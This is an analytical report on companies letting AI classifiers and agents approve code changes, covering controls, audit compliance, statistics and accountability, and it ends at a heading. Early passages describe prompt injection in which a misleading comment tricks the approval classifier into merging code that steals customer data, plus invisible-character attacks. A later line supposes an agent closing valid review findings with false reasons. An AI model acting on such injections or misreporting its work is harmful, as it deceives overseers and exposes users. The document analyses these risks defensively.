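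An attacker can hide such a line in many parts of a code change, including comments, file contents and the description. Suppose an agent working on the sign-up page reads a website where an attacker has planted instructions, and follows them. It adds code that sends each new customer's details to the attacker, with a comment claiming that the edit only adjusts colours and that the security team has already rated it low risk. The classifier reads the comment with the code. If the comment leads it to rate the change low risk, the system approves the change, which merges without anyone reading it.

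Vercel's main defence is to limit what the classifier can do. It has no tools, so it cannot run code, open files or contact other systems. It can return only two labels, one of which leads to approval and the other to a warning. If the model fails or returns something invalid, the change goes to a person.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injection* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar design. In its example, an assistant must find the month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no other powers reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as one.

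For a merge system, however, that single wrong answer is enough for an attack to succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that untrusted text should never be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences, and Vercel's classifier triggers an approval. An attacker would use prompt injection on a change that deserved a high-risk label, so the worst case is that a harmful change to as many as 99 files merges without review. Phamous and colleagues describe a milder worst case, in which one low-risk change is approved automatically. They also rely on revert and rollback rates to reveal problems, but code that quietly copies customer details may not lead to a revert or a rollback.

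The defences that don't depend on the model's judgement are stronger. Changes to protected paths still need the owners' approval, however the classifier rates them. Changes from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts are assessed but never approved automatically. This protects Vercel from strangers, but not from a trusted employee's agent that has picked up hostile instructions, as in the sign-up example. David C also recommends fixed limits on what a system can do over attempts to filter out malicious text, and suggests that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person.

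Vercel also removes invisible Unicode characters from the classifier's input, which an attacker can use to write instructions that a model reads but a person can't see. Phamous and colleagues cite GlassWorm, a campaign that affected at least 151 GitHub repositories, as an example of such prompt injection. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* instead describes it as an attack that hid malicious code in the invisible characters. Cleaning the classifier's input does not clean the code that merges, so the classifier would assess a version of the change without the hidden code. Sending any change with unexpected invisible characters to a person would deal with both attacks, though the rule would need exceptions for emoji and right-to-left languages, which use some of these characters legitimately.

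Vercel tests each new release of the classifier against three attacks, which use invisible characters, misleading markup and misleading code comments. The classifier has to resist all three. These tests can reveal that an update has broken a defence, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until it works.

Vercel rejected some common defences. Repeating the instructions after the untrusted text still let between 5.5% and 85.6% of attacks succeed in the research it cites, and more than 95% of attacks that adapted to the defence. Converting special characters in the input so that they can't pass for markup garbles legitimate code. Phamous and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences with success rates of 71% to 100%, and they accept that no single defence stops every attack.

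### After the trial

Vercel made the scheme permanent in the monorepo in April 2026 and said it was extending it to more repositories through the same three phases. It doesn't appear to have published results from any of them. Those results would help show how well the scheme works elsewhere, because the first repository contains a lot of documentation, marketing pages and interface code, where changes are easy to label low-risk and faults are easy to see and undo. A repository that mainly processes payments or stores customer data would have fewer eligible changes, and a missed fault there would do more harm. The agent that Vercel sells to customers has less autonomy. It suggests improvements to a change, but needs a person's approval to reverse a bad release or open a change to fix it.

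## Intercom and smaller companies: choosing repositories and satisfying auditors

Vercel's classifier estimates only how much harm a change could do, while the AI approver at Intercom, which sells customer-service software, also checks whether the change is correct. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026), the approver approves 19.2% of changes with no human reviewer. Agents do the work on more than 93% of changes in the company's two main codebases. Merged code reaches the live service in 12 minutes on average, so approving a change is close to releasing it.

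### The checks on each Intercom change

Intercom gives each part of a code review to a separate agent. One judges whether the change's description explains the problem, and another checks whether the edits match the description. Others look for logical errors, safety problems and departures from good practice. Engineers write the guidance these agents follow, including facts about Intercom's products, and mark the agents' comments as helpful or unhelpful so that the team can refine the guidance.

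The agents also follow a change's effects through the rest of the codebase, which Vercel's classifier can't do. When Intercom tested the approver on past changes, it flagged a one-line text edit as wrong. The team assumed this was a false alarm, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation check elsewhere in the code.

Engineers later reverted some of the past changes in this test, but Intercom gives no total for how many of those the approver would have stopped. One good catch shows that the approver can find such a fault, but not how often it misses one.

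Intercom's approver refuses changes that are too large, complex or broad, and the author has to split them. The company describes no other limit on eligibility. It gives no line count or list of protected paths, so outsiders can't tell whether the approver may pass changes to login or payment code. AI evaluates about 60% of all changes and approves roughly a third of those. Engineers can ask for a human review of any change.

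### What Intercom's revert rates measure

Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. Approvals were 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes written by Anthropic's Claude and approved by the AI approver went through. Intercom gives no revert count for those 497, though its remark that it doesn't expect the figure "to hold at zero forever" suggests there were none. The pilot alone is weak evidence, since a true revert rate of 3% could still produce no reverts in 100 changes.

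Other companies quote larger figures from the article. In backend code, which runs on servers, engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. In frontend code, which runs in the user's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%.

These rates compare who wrote the code, not who approved it. If agents produce 93% of changes and an AI approves 19.2%, people reviewed at least 79% of the agents' changes. Suppose engineers reverted 0.4% of the agent changes that people approved and 1% of those that the AI approved. The combined rate would be only about 0.5%, even though the AI-approved changes were reverted two and a half times as often. Intercom could show whether such a gap exists by publishing separate revert rates for the two groups.

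The human-written changes are also an odd comparison group, because they make up at most 7% of the total and engineers may write by hand mainly what they think an agent would get wrong. Meta's ratios have the same selection problem.

Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused an outage. That would be true at any company that required a person to approve every change, however good its reviewers were. Over nine months, downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, but the company changed many other things besides its approvals in that time.

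### Rewind, Customer.io and Ona

Three smaller companies have published descriptions of similar schemes. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes Rewind's scheme. Rewind backs up other companies' data. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* (Bates) covers Customer.io, which sends marketing messages for businesses. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) covers Ona, which sells the review tool it uses.

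| | Rewind | Customer.io | Ona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All in some of its GitHub organisations, selected ones in others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Size limit | About 10,000 lines | No figure, but larger changes need more evidence | Under 1,000 lines |
| Changes that always go to a person | Login, permissions, secrets, encryption, infrastructure and approval rules, plus a list for each repository | Architecture, infrastructure and breaking changes | Database migrations, shared message formats, infrastructure, CI settings, login, permissions, audit logs and monitoring |
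| Share approved by AI | About 40% | Over 60% | Not stated |
| Evidence published | One trial week and one live week, with no reverts or incidents | Over 500 changes in three months, with no incidents | Four weeks before and after, for speed only |
| Coverage threshold | None | None | None |

Rewind's scheme has the most detailed rules. More than a dozen AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem, such as data leaking from one customer to another or logs too thin to diagnose a failure at night. Ordinary code, which engineers can test, then turns their findings into a verdict. A policy file lists the file paths where the AI can never approve changes. An AI model proposed a list for each of Rewind's 400 or so repositories, and people checked the lists one by one, removing some paths and adding others.

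North argues that line count is a poor guide to risk. A 12-line migration that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and stop the service, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. Rewind limits changes to 10,000 lines because no reviewer can keep track of more, not because larger changes are riskier. Ona and Intercom use size partly as a sign of risk, so their size limits alone could let the dangerous migration through. Ona stops it with a separate ban on migrations.

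Before launch, Rewind simulated its reviewers on about 3,000 past changes to predict the approval rate, the cost and disagreements with the original human reviewers. It then ran a week in observe mode and required 90% agreement with human reviewers before going live. Agreement on the changes that the AI approved has been about 99%. The average cost has been about 73 cents a change, compared with 5.4 cents for Vercel's single classifier.

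That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because people approve most changes. If reviewers accept 98 of every 100 changes, software that approved changes at random would agree with them on about 98% of its approvals. A stricter test would measure how often the AI would have approved changes that people rejected.

The results also cover very few changes. At 40 changes a day, a working week yields about 80 automatic approvals, so the true revert rate could be almost 4%. North calls the figures directional and says that many of the approved changes only update the version number of an internal library that has already passed its own tests.

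Rewind is weak at handling later edits. After an author pushes a fix, the AI by default checks only whether the earlier problems are gone. This costs about a tenth as much as a full review and avoids endless rounds of comments, but it can miss a new fault in the fix. Vercel appears to reassess each new version of a change.

Customer.io's approver first rates a change's complexity from the lines, files and components it touches, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions. After that, it considers evidence of quality, such as test coverage, feature flags and a rollback plan. Good tests can make the approver more confident in a complicated change but cannot make it count as simple, so an agent can't get a redesign approved just by adding hundreds of tests.

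In one case, Customer.io's approver found a fault that the tests had missed. A developer wrote a background job that needed only an ID, an activity count and a date for each user. The job sent an outside service an existing data object that also contained names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The approver followed the data through the code and sent the change to a person.

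Bates reports no incidents after more than 500 AI approvals. At Meta's rate of two incidents per thousand changes, 500 changes would cause one incident on average, and more than a third of the time they would cause none. A revert rate would be more informative, but Bates doesn't give one.

Ona spent two weeks noting which human reviews added nothing beyond approval, then based its six criteria on what it found. Engineers can't label their own changes as low-risk. The head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria, the AI's instructions or the choice of model.

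The median wait for a first approval at Ona fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Merged changes by human authors rose from 1,316 to 4,149 over four weeks, though the number of contributors rose only from 39 to 43. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so automatic approval may not explain the whole increase. Stark does not report reverts or incidents, which matter more when the number of changes triples.

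### What makes a repository eligible

None of the four companies has published a test for whether a whole repository qualifies, but their rules and the reasons they give point to four conditions.

| Condition | What a team can check | What should rule a repository out |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tests | Whether the tests fail on planted faults and on bugs from the past year | Tests that fail at random, so that people rerun them until they pass |
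| Clear ownership | Whether a named team is on call for the code | Code whose authors have left and that nobody maintains |
| Quick reversal | Whether the team can restore the previous version in minutes without losing data | Changes that delete or rewrite stored data |
| No regulated data | Whether the code handles card numbers, health records or financial accounts | A legal or contractual duty that names who must approve |

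An internal dashboard that only reads data could meet all four conditions. A billing service might have better tests and a more attentive team, but would fail the last condition and probably the third, because restoring the old code doesn't refund customers whom the faulty version overcharged. Rewind relaxes the last condition. It holds customers' most critical data, so excluding every repository near that data would leave little to automate, and it excludes particular paths instead. Customer.io's background job shows the weakness of this approach, since personal data can leak through code that nobody has listed.

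The four companies are vaguest about tests. Rewind uses an AI reviewer to assess whether the tests check the new behaviour, and Customer.io treats coverage as one piece of evidence. Ona says a small fix in a well-tested file needs little review, but its six criteria don't mention tests. All three require CI to pass or rely on it in practice, but a repository with almost no tests can pass CI easily.

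*Policy-based auto-approval*, a readiness checklist from the consultancy VirtusLab, is firmer on this point. It requires reliable tests and expects every agent-written change to have a named human owner. It also requires software to sort every change into green, yellow or red, and to give the same change the same colour every time, which a language model can't guarantee. Rewind's verdict code always gives the same verdict for the same findings, but the findings come from models and may vary between runs.

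VirtusLab's checklist also requires at least 60% of changes to be green and merge automatically, with a suggested 40% for teams that work on payments or security. Customer.io would meet the 60% target and Intercom would not, but Intercom's lower share may only mean that its approver is more cautious. A required share also gives teams a reason to loosen their rules. To guard against this, VirtusLab, which sells consulting on AI adoption, recommends tracking defects alongside the share. The checklist doesn't require quick reversal.

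The checklist's best evidence comes from Zalando, an online fashion retailer. VirtusLab reports that Zalando based its classifier's rules on its own past incidents and now automatically approves 33% of changes. Zalando's engineers also split changes to get them past the classifier. Intercom's size rule encourages splitting too, which Intercom considers a benefit because small changes are easier to understand and reverse. That holds only if each piece is safe by itself. To catch unsafe splits, a team can assess related changes from one author or agent together.

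### What SOC 2 auditors ask

Many business customers won't buy a service without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets out the criteria for these reports in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

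Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, among other steps. It doesn't specify who must approve them or require the approver to be a person. Criterion CC5.1 comes with a note that management should separate incompatible duties, such as writing a change and approving it, and should find alternative controls where separation isn't practical. The AICPA calls such notes points of focus. They are guidance, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one.

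Auditors compare what a company did with what its policy promised. According to Strac, a compliance vendor, they sample merged changes and check that each went through the required review. Company policies are often stricter than the audit criterion. Clerk's *Change Management Policy*, for example, requires at least one approver with suitable knowledge of the area. A company with a policy like this would breach it by letting software approve a change alone, so it has to rewrite the policy before turning on automatic approval.

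### Financial reporting and payment cards

SOX requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. The law doesn't mention code review, but code that calculates revenue affects the accounts, and anyone who can write and release that code alone could falsify them. IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria* explains that companies usually assess these controls with a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing bodies, and that the AICPA adapted its criteria from the same framework. The principle about separating duties, which allows alternatives, therefore also applies to SOX controls.

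COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) sets minimum expectations for eight kinds of AI use. According to Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, companies should match the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use and to how far the AI's output drives automated processes. An AI approver whose verdict merges code drives an automated process directly, so the advice points towards more human involvement for financial code. Meta excludes code within the scope of SOX from its automatic route.

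The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. Companies that handle card data must review their own code before release, and WithPCI, a site that reprints the standard, shows they may do so manually, automatically or both. A manual review also needs a knowledgeable reviewer other than the author, and then management approval, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, "management" can mean someone formally accountable for releases who is neither author nor reviewer, so a manual review can involve three people.

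Automated review avoids that rule but not the others. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* calls for documented approval by "authorized parties", along with tests and a procedure for returning to a secure state. Requirement 6.5.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) separates roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach the live system. The council explains that this makes fraud harder because two people would have to collude. Small teams may use other procedural controls that keep people accountable. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council invited comments on the standard in June and July 2026, so the wording may change.

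Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to steal card numbers. If a colleague must approve each change, the engineer has to deceive or recruit that colleague, whereas getting past an AI approver takes only the right wording. An AI approver may therefore be a weaker defence against fraud, even if it is better than a tired colleague at finding honest mistakes.

### Whether a consistent process is enough

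Phamous and colleagues argue that a company can satisfy compliance frameworks without manual review by a colleague if a well-defined, consistent and auditable process authorises, documents, tests and approves every change. They add that 52% of approvals under mandatory review left no documentation, whereas the classifier now records its evidence and reasons for every change. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance worked on the scheme from the start, and the company says that it kept its SOC 2 compliance throughout.

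This reading fits the wording of the SOC 2 criterion well but the card standard less well, because a consistent process can still let one person control a change from start to finish. The classifier's written reasons also cover only risk, so they don't show that anyone tested the change.

Before expanding the scheme, Intercom worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that its automated reviews and the evidence they leave meet the requirements of SOC 2, the American health-privacy law HIPAA and several other frameworks. Intercom labels every AI-approved change and stores the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge, so an auditor finds the same kinds of record as for a human approval. This is Intercom's account, and an auditor's agreement on a design is weaker evidence than a type 2 report, which covers how well the controls worked over a period.

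Rewind involved its compliance lead before going live and prepared two documents for auditors. One matches each control to a mechanism and the evidence for it. The other assesses 13 ways the system could fail, such as a malicious change getting through or a new model judging less well. Rewind rated all 13 risks low or minimal with its safeguards in place. It also reviews the system every quarter, comparing revert rates for AI-approved and human-approved changes, a comparison that Intercom's article doesn't include. North doesn't report that an auditor has accepted the scheme.

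Other evidence suggests that automatic approval still causes trouble in audits. *Handling compliance controls for pull request reviews in GitOps manifest repos*, a post on the user forum of the compliance software company Vanta, describes a team whose test releases merge automatically. Vanta reports a finding each time, and somebody has to dismiss it by hand. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, on the same forum, RK asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit with no human approver for some changes and what evidence the auditor wanted.

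The criteria also offer support for requiring a person, since one of the AICPA's points of focus is that competent personnel with sufficient authority should carry out controls. On a strict reading, software has no authority and can only supply information to someone who does. Defenders of automatic approval can reply that managers exercised their authority when they approved the rules, and that the software only applies them. This reply is strongest for narrow, predictable changes, such as version updates, because a manager can foresee what the rules will allow. It is weaker when a language model judges each case, because nobody can know beforehand what it will approve.

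### Who is accountable when no person approved

Companies usually say that the engineer who ships a change is accountable for it. Intercom expects that engineer to watch it go live and be ready to reverse it. At Rewind, the AI may review a change written by an agent, but a person must click the merge button and becomes accountable for the result. At Ona, a person always merges, and Stark treats the merge click as the approval event for SOC 2.

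The click doesn't necessarily show that a second person was involved. Stark reports that engineers now merge as soon as the AI approves, while they still have the work in mind, which suggests that they often merge their own changes. In that case, the same person has requested the code and released it, with only software reviewing it. Rewind's rule has the same gap if the engineer who set the agent to work may also merge. Requiring someone else to click would separate the duties, but it would add little checking unless that person read the change, which is the work the scheme was meant to save.

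An approval record doesn't show how much anyone read, either. Voss points out that a careful review, a quick click on 400 lines and an automatic merge all leave the same record. EY, an accounting firm, observes more generally that many organisations can control an AI system's final output but can't consistently show how it reached a decision. With labels like Intercom's, an investigator can at least see which approvals came from software.

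Accountability is also hard to assign for the 497 changes at Intercom that Claude wrote and the AI approver passed, because the engineer who started the work, the obvious person to hold accountable, may never have read the code. It would be fairer to hold that engineer responsible for the request and for watching the release, and whoever owns the approval rules responsible for what those rules let through. The AICPA's guidance supports the second part by placing responsibility for a control with management, or other designated staff, in the part of the business where the risk lies. Ona comes closest to this division because it names the executive who must approve changes to its rules. If a faulty change meets all six criteria and causes an outage, that executive should have to explain why the criteria allowed it.

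## PagerDuty: evidence required before a kind of change can skip review

Rewind watched its AI reviewers for a week before they went live, and Vercel spent about three weeks tuning its classifier. PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers when a system fails, wants a longer and more detailed record. Its *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a plan to judge each kind of change separately and let an agent merge one kind without review only after people have approved enough examples of it. PagerDuty has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI agents for responding to incidents, as ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’* reports.

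### Fifty groups

The team analysed a few thousand changes merged over six months and sorted them into ten categories, ordered by usual risk. Documentation, configuration and dependency updates are at the low end, and new features and changes to database structure are at the high end. Each change also gets an impact tier from one to five, based on how far its effects reach and how hard it would be to undo. A tier-five change might be a mechanical edit to one file, while a tier-one change might span several services. Combining the categories and tiers gives fifty groups.

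A language model assigns both labels twice. One classifier reads the ticket (the written request for the work) and the agent's plan before the agent writes any code, so that risky work can get extra oversight early. Another reads the finished change and confirms or corrects the first labels. PagerDuty compares the labels with human ones and monitors the classifier's accuracy, because a wrong label could let a change skip review based on the track record of a different kind of work.

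A group of changes qualifies for automatic approval when PagerDuty has seen enough examples and the group's changeless approval rate is above a set threshold. That rate is the share of agent-written changes that a person approved without asking for revisions. PagerDuty has not published the required number of examples or the thresholds. A person still reviews any work that has no explicit policy.

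The repository has to qualify too. *98.7% adoption was the easy part* (Reddy, 2026) lists staged rollouts, meaningful test coverage, mutation testing in CI and a service mesh (software that manages traffic between services) as requirements. This list is more specific than anything Intercom, Rewind, Customer.io or Ona has published, but it also has no thresholds.

To decide where to start, PagerDuty estimated how long each change took from the timing of commits (saved sets of edits). About 97% took less than a full working day, and more than half took under an hour. Multiplying time by frequency shows which groups of changes take the most effort, and each group's labels show how risky it would be to automate.

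In July 2026 the classifiers were running on real tickets, plans and changes, but the system was not merging anything. Bird (2026), one of its designers, wrote on 27 August in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* that PagerDuty was "not letting agents ship code yet" but was working towards it. The company doesn't appear to have announced any automatic merges since.

### What approval without edits measures

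The changeless approval rate counts approvals without edits equally, whether the change was excellent or the reviewer barely read it. PagerDuty treats this as the measure's main weakness. Agents may make it worse, because practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that polished code "can lower the reviewer's guard". A high rate is also common where nobody has set a policy. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of merged agent changes in public repositories had only their original commit, as did most merged human changes.

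In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent changes after they were merged into popular public repositories. Within 30 days, 4.5% needed a verified fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same repositories. The agents date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

Their results give some support to the changeless approval rate. Within one repository, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, and a change that nobody sends back usually has few commits. Across all repositories, however, the changes that later needed fixing had received slightly less review, and the number of commits made no difference. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) studied 1,210 merged agent bug fixes with a tool that scans code for quality problems, and also concluded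 that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

PagerDuty names two further problems. Early approval rates may be too high, because engineers who adopt the system early tend to believe in it, tolerate its mistakes and interpret doubtful results in its favour. And if agents' changes are approved more often, the cause could be fewer errors or just more readable code.

PagerDuty suggests review time and depth as signs of how carefully people looked. A more direct check, which PagerDuty doesn't propose, would be to plant known faults in a few agent changes, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the faults before merging. The catch rate would show how reliable the approvals are.

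### How many faultless changes a group needs

Suppose PagerDuty wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes in a group are faulty. If 1% were faulty, the chance of *n* faultless changes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. About 300 consecutive faultless changes are therefore enough. If the sample contains one fault, it has to include 473 changes, and if it contains two, 628.

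*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses the same calculation to decide which AI outputs an organisation can release without expert review. Cho and Sun tested it on questions about financial reports, with an error tolerance of 5%. As experts evaluated more answers, the share that the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to about 24%, with errors at about 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores from an AI checker, either exceeded the tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

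Cho and Sun also prove that extra AI runs can't, in general, replace human judgements of quality. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance, so halving the gap takes about four times as many. A group with a true fault rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but would get through 299 changes without a fault only 22% of the time. A group with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

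Testing fifty groups at once requires more evidence from each one. If every group had a fault rate of exactly 1%, two or three would probably pass by luck. To keep the chance of any wrong approval at 5%, a company can divide the 5% by 50 and require 688 faultless changes from each group. Cho and Sun use a refinement that starts with the same requirement and lowers it as groups pass.

PagerDuty (2026) makes more than 600 production changes a week. The table is based on the generous assumption that agents write all of them and none is faulty.

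| Group's share of changes | Changes a week | Time to reach 299 | Time to reach 688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 2% (an even split) | 12 | 25 weeks | 57 weeks |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 9.6 years | 22 years |

These times also assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they catch half, as in the experiment with planted problems, 299 clean approvals show only that the fault rate is below about 2%, and showing that it is below 1% takes 598. If they catch a tenth, it takes nearly 3,000.

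Rare kinds of change may never build up enough evidence to qualify, but having people review them takes little time because there are so few. Evidence accumulates fastest for the kinds of change where automatic approval would save the most time.

A company also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it restarts the count after each fault and waits for 299 clean changes in a row, a group of changes with a fault rate of exactly 1% will eventually pass, after about 1,900 changes on average. Those changes will include about 19 faults, all of which should count against the group.

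### What pooling groups costs

PagerDuty says one rule can cover several groups where that makes sense. If PagerDuty also pooled the groups' evidence, small groups could qualify much sooner, but a safe group's results could hide problems in a risky one.

Suppose a pool is 95% documentation changes, with a fault rate of 0.1%, and 5% configuration changes, with a fault rate of 5%. The combined fault rate is about 0.35%, below 1%. A sample of 299 would contain only about 15 configuration changes, and there is a 46% chance that none of them would be faulty. So the pool could easily qualify even though 5% of its configuration changes are faulty.

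The mix of work can also shift after approval. If configuration work grew to half the pool because agents found it easier to merge, the combined fault rate would rise to about 2.6%, even if the quality of both kinds of work stayed the same.

Pooling is safer among neighbouring tiers of one category, where the work is similar. A company could also require a minimum number of faultless changes from each group in the pool. For example, it could require 59, which is enough to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. That minimum would probably have stopped the configuration changes from skipping review.

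### When the approval data stops

Once a group of changes merges automatically, nobody approves them, so PagerDuty loses the measure that justified skipping review. The company plans to have people review a sample of the merged changes and to track reverts, follow-up fixes, failed releases, rollbacks and incidents.

Reviewing a small sample of changes is a slow way to detect a rise in faults. Suppose a group has 60 changes a week, people review a random tenth of them after the merge, and the fault rate rises to 5%. Reviewers who catch every fault would need about 20 reviews on average to find the first one. That would take a little over three weeks, during which about nine other faulty changes would have merged and gone unreviewed.

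Outcome measures cover every change but need careful definition. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, a later bug fix touched the same files after 22.9% of agent merges, but the fix was verified as repairing the original merge for only about a fifth as many merges. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so counting a change as faultless after a week would miss many faults. The same agent also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. If an agent's repairs can merge automatically too, faults could increase without anyone noticing unless the company counts those repairs. PagerDuty already uses a broad outcome measure. It records any change that needs a rollback, an urgent fix or other unplanned work as a failure, even if customers notice nothing.

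PagerDuty suggests periodically returning a group to full human review and comparing the results, to test for bias among early users. If the changeless approval rate falls, either the agent has gotten worse or the earlier reviewers were too lenient, and both are reasons to tighten the policy.

Full review would also keep people in practice. Bird cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases and removes the practice that prepares them for those. Bird applies this to engineers who respond to incidents and points out that airlines require pilots to train in simulators and fly some segments by hand. Reviewers who have not read a kind of change for a year may also struggle when they have to review it again.

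### Why a new model may need fresh evidence

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the AI system stays the same, so a group's old record is weaker evidence after the model changes.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days and found that engineers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans, and changes by Devin, another coding agent, about 1.3 times as often. Two versions of one agent probably differ less, and the newer version is usually better overall. But it may make different mistakes, and a group's record covers one narrow kind of work, at which the newer version may not be better.

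Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a reliability claim should cover one exact configuration, including the model version, its tools and its access rights. Some updates would void the claim, others would require partial retesting, and the rest would not affect it. The claim would also fail if approval logs showed that people were accepting changes by reflex.

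Restarting the count after every model update would be impractical. A group with 12 changes a week needs 25 weeks to reach 299, so if the company changed models twice a year, the evidence would expire about as soon as the group qualified. A rolling 60-day record like the one Meta uses for runbooks would hold only about 100 of this group's changes. A company could instead have the new model redo recent tickets in observe mode, then require a shorter run of reviewed changes, such as the 59 that rule out a 5% fault rate. This would catch a serious decline quickly but could miss a rise in the fault rate from 0.5% to 1%.

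### Who withdraws permission

PagerDuty's engineering leaders decide when to withdraw permission. Outcome measures inform them but do not change the policy automatically, partly because the decision depends on more than the agent's record. For example, leaders may accept less risk before a major launch even if nothing has gone wrong. PagerDuty considers it more important that permission is part of a policy outside the agent, so that people can narrow or remove it at any time. Reddy reports some support for controls outside the agent. In tests designed to make agents break the company's coding standards, agents complied 80% of the time when prompted to follow them and 93% when the system enforced them.

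*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, takes the opposite view. An agent would earn a level of autonomy for each class of task and lose it automatically when a measure passed its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. At the highest level, agents could merge and release without supervision only if this automatic withdrawal was in place.

Speed is the main argument for automatic withdrawal. If leaders review the figures once a month, a group with 60 changes a week merges about 260 more before anyone acts. Leaders may also be tempted to wait unless they have set their stopping conditions in advance, as Vercel has.

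The main argument against it is false alarms. With 60 changes a week and an acceptable fault rate of 0.5%, at least one fault would appear in about a quarter of weeks, so a rule that removed permission after a single fault would often remove it from a group whose fault rate was acceptable. Requiring two faults in a week would cut false alarms to about one every 27 weeks. If the fault rate rose to 5%, the first week's changes would trigger this rule 81% of the time, although some of those faults would take longer to be found.

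A company could combine the two approaches by letting software suspend automatic merging and having leaders decide whether to restore it. PagerDuty already lets software halt releases, since a failed test of a customer task, such as receiving an alert, stops a rollout until somebody investigates. If software wrongly suspended a group of 60 changes a week, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 15 hours a week until the leaders reinstated the group.

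## Anthropic: zero, one or two human approvals by risk

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already merges some changes that no person has approved, whereas PagerDuty is still collecting evidence before it lets agents merge anything. Software decides how many people must approve each of the team's other changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the process. Anthropic's language model, Claude, writes about 90% of the team's code. Anthropic sells Claude and, since November 2026, a set of reviewing agents built on this practice, so it gains if other companies adopt the practice.

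The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, without a rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write, and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because time saved on review doesn't help if engineers spend it fixing faults. The one human may be the author, so a change can meet the target without a second person seeing it.

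### Checks before approval

Most of the review happens before the author submits the change. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, and shows the engineer the results, such as a screenshot to compare with the design. Another agent then reviews the edits without seeing the conversation that produced them.

After a change is submitted, CI runs the tests on several platforms along with the other automatic checks, and any failure blocks the merge. Several AI agents also search the change for bugs in parallel, comparing it with its stated purpose and the rest of the repository. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts it as a comment only if enough of them agree. A separate AI review looks for security problems.

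A change can't merge until every finding from either review has been fixed or closed with a reason, according to a Japanese summary of the article, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. An agent that wrote the change could close a correct finding by giving a plausible but wrong reason.

### Three tiers of approval

A classifier then reads the change and assigns it to one of three risk tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
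|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use only, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt (Claude's standing instructions) | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can require human approval even when the tier requires none. Changes to some paths always need it. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and CI files among these paths, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The updater is included because Claude Code runs on users' own computers, where a broken updater could block the release that fixes it.

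The flag rule in the low tier leaves a gap. An addition behind a switched-off flag is harmless when it merges, but it reaches users once somebody turns the flag on, possibly before anyone has read the code. Much therefore depends on the rollout. Anthropic's employees normally get new behaviour first, and public releases then go out in stages.

### What the revert figures leave out

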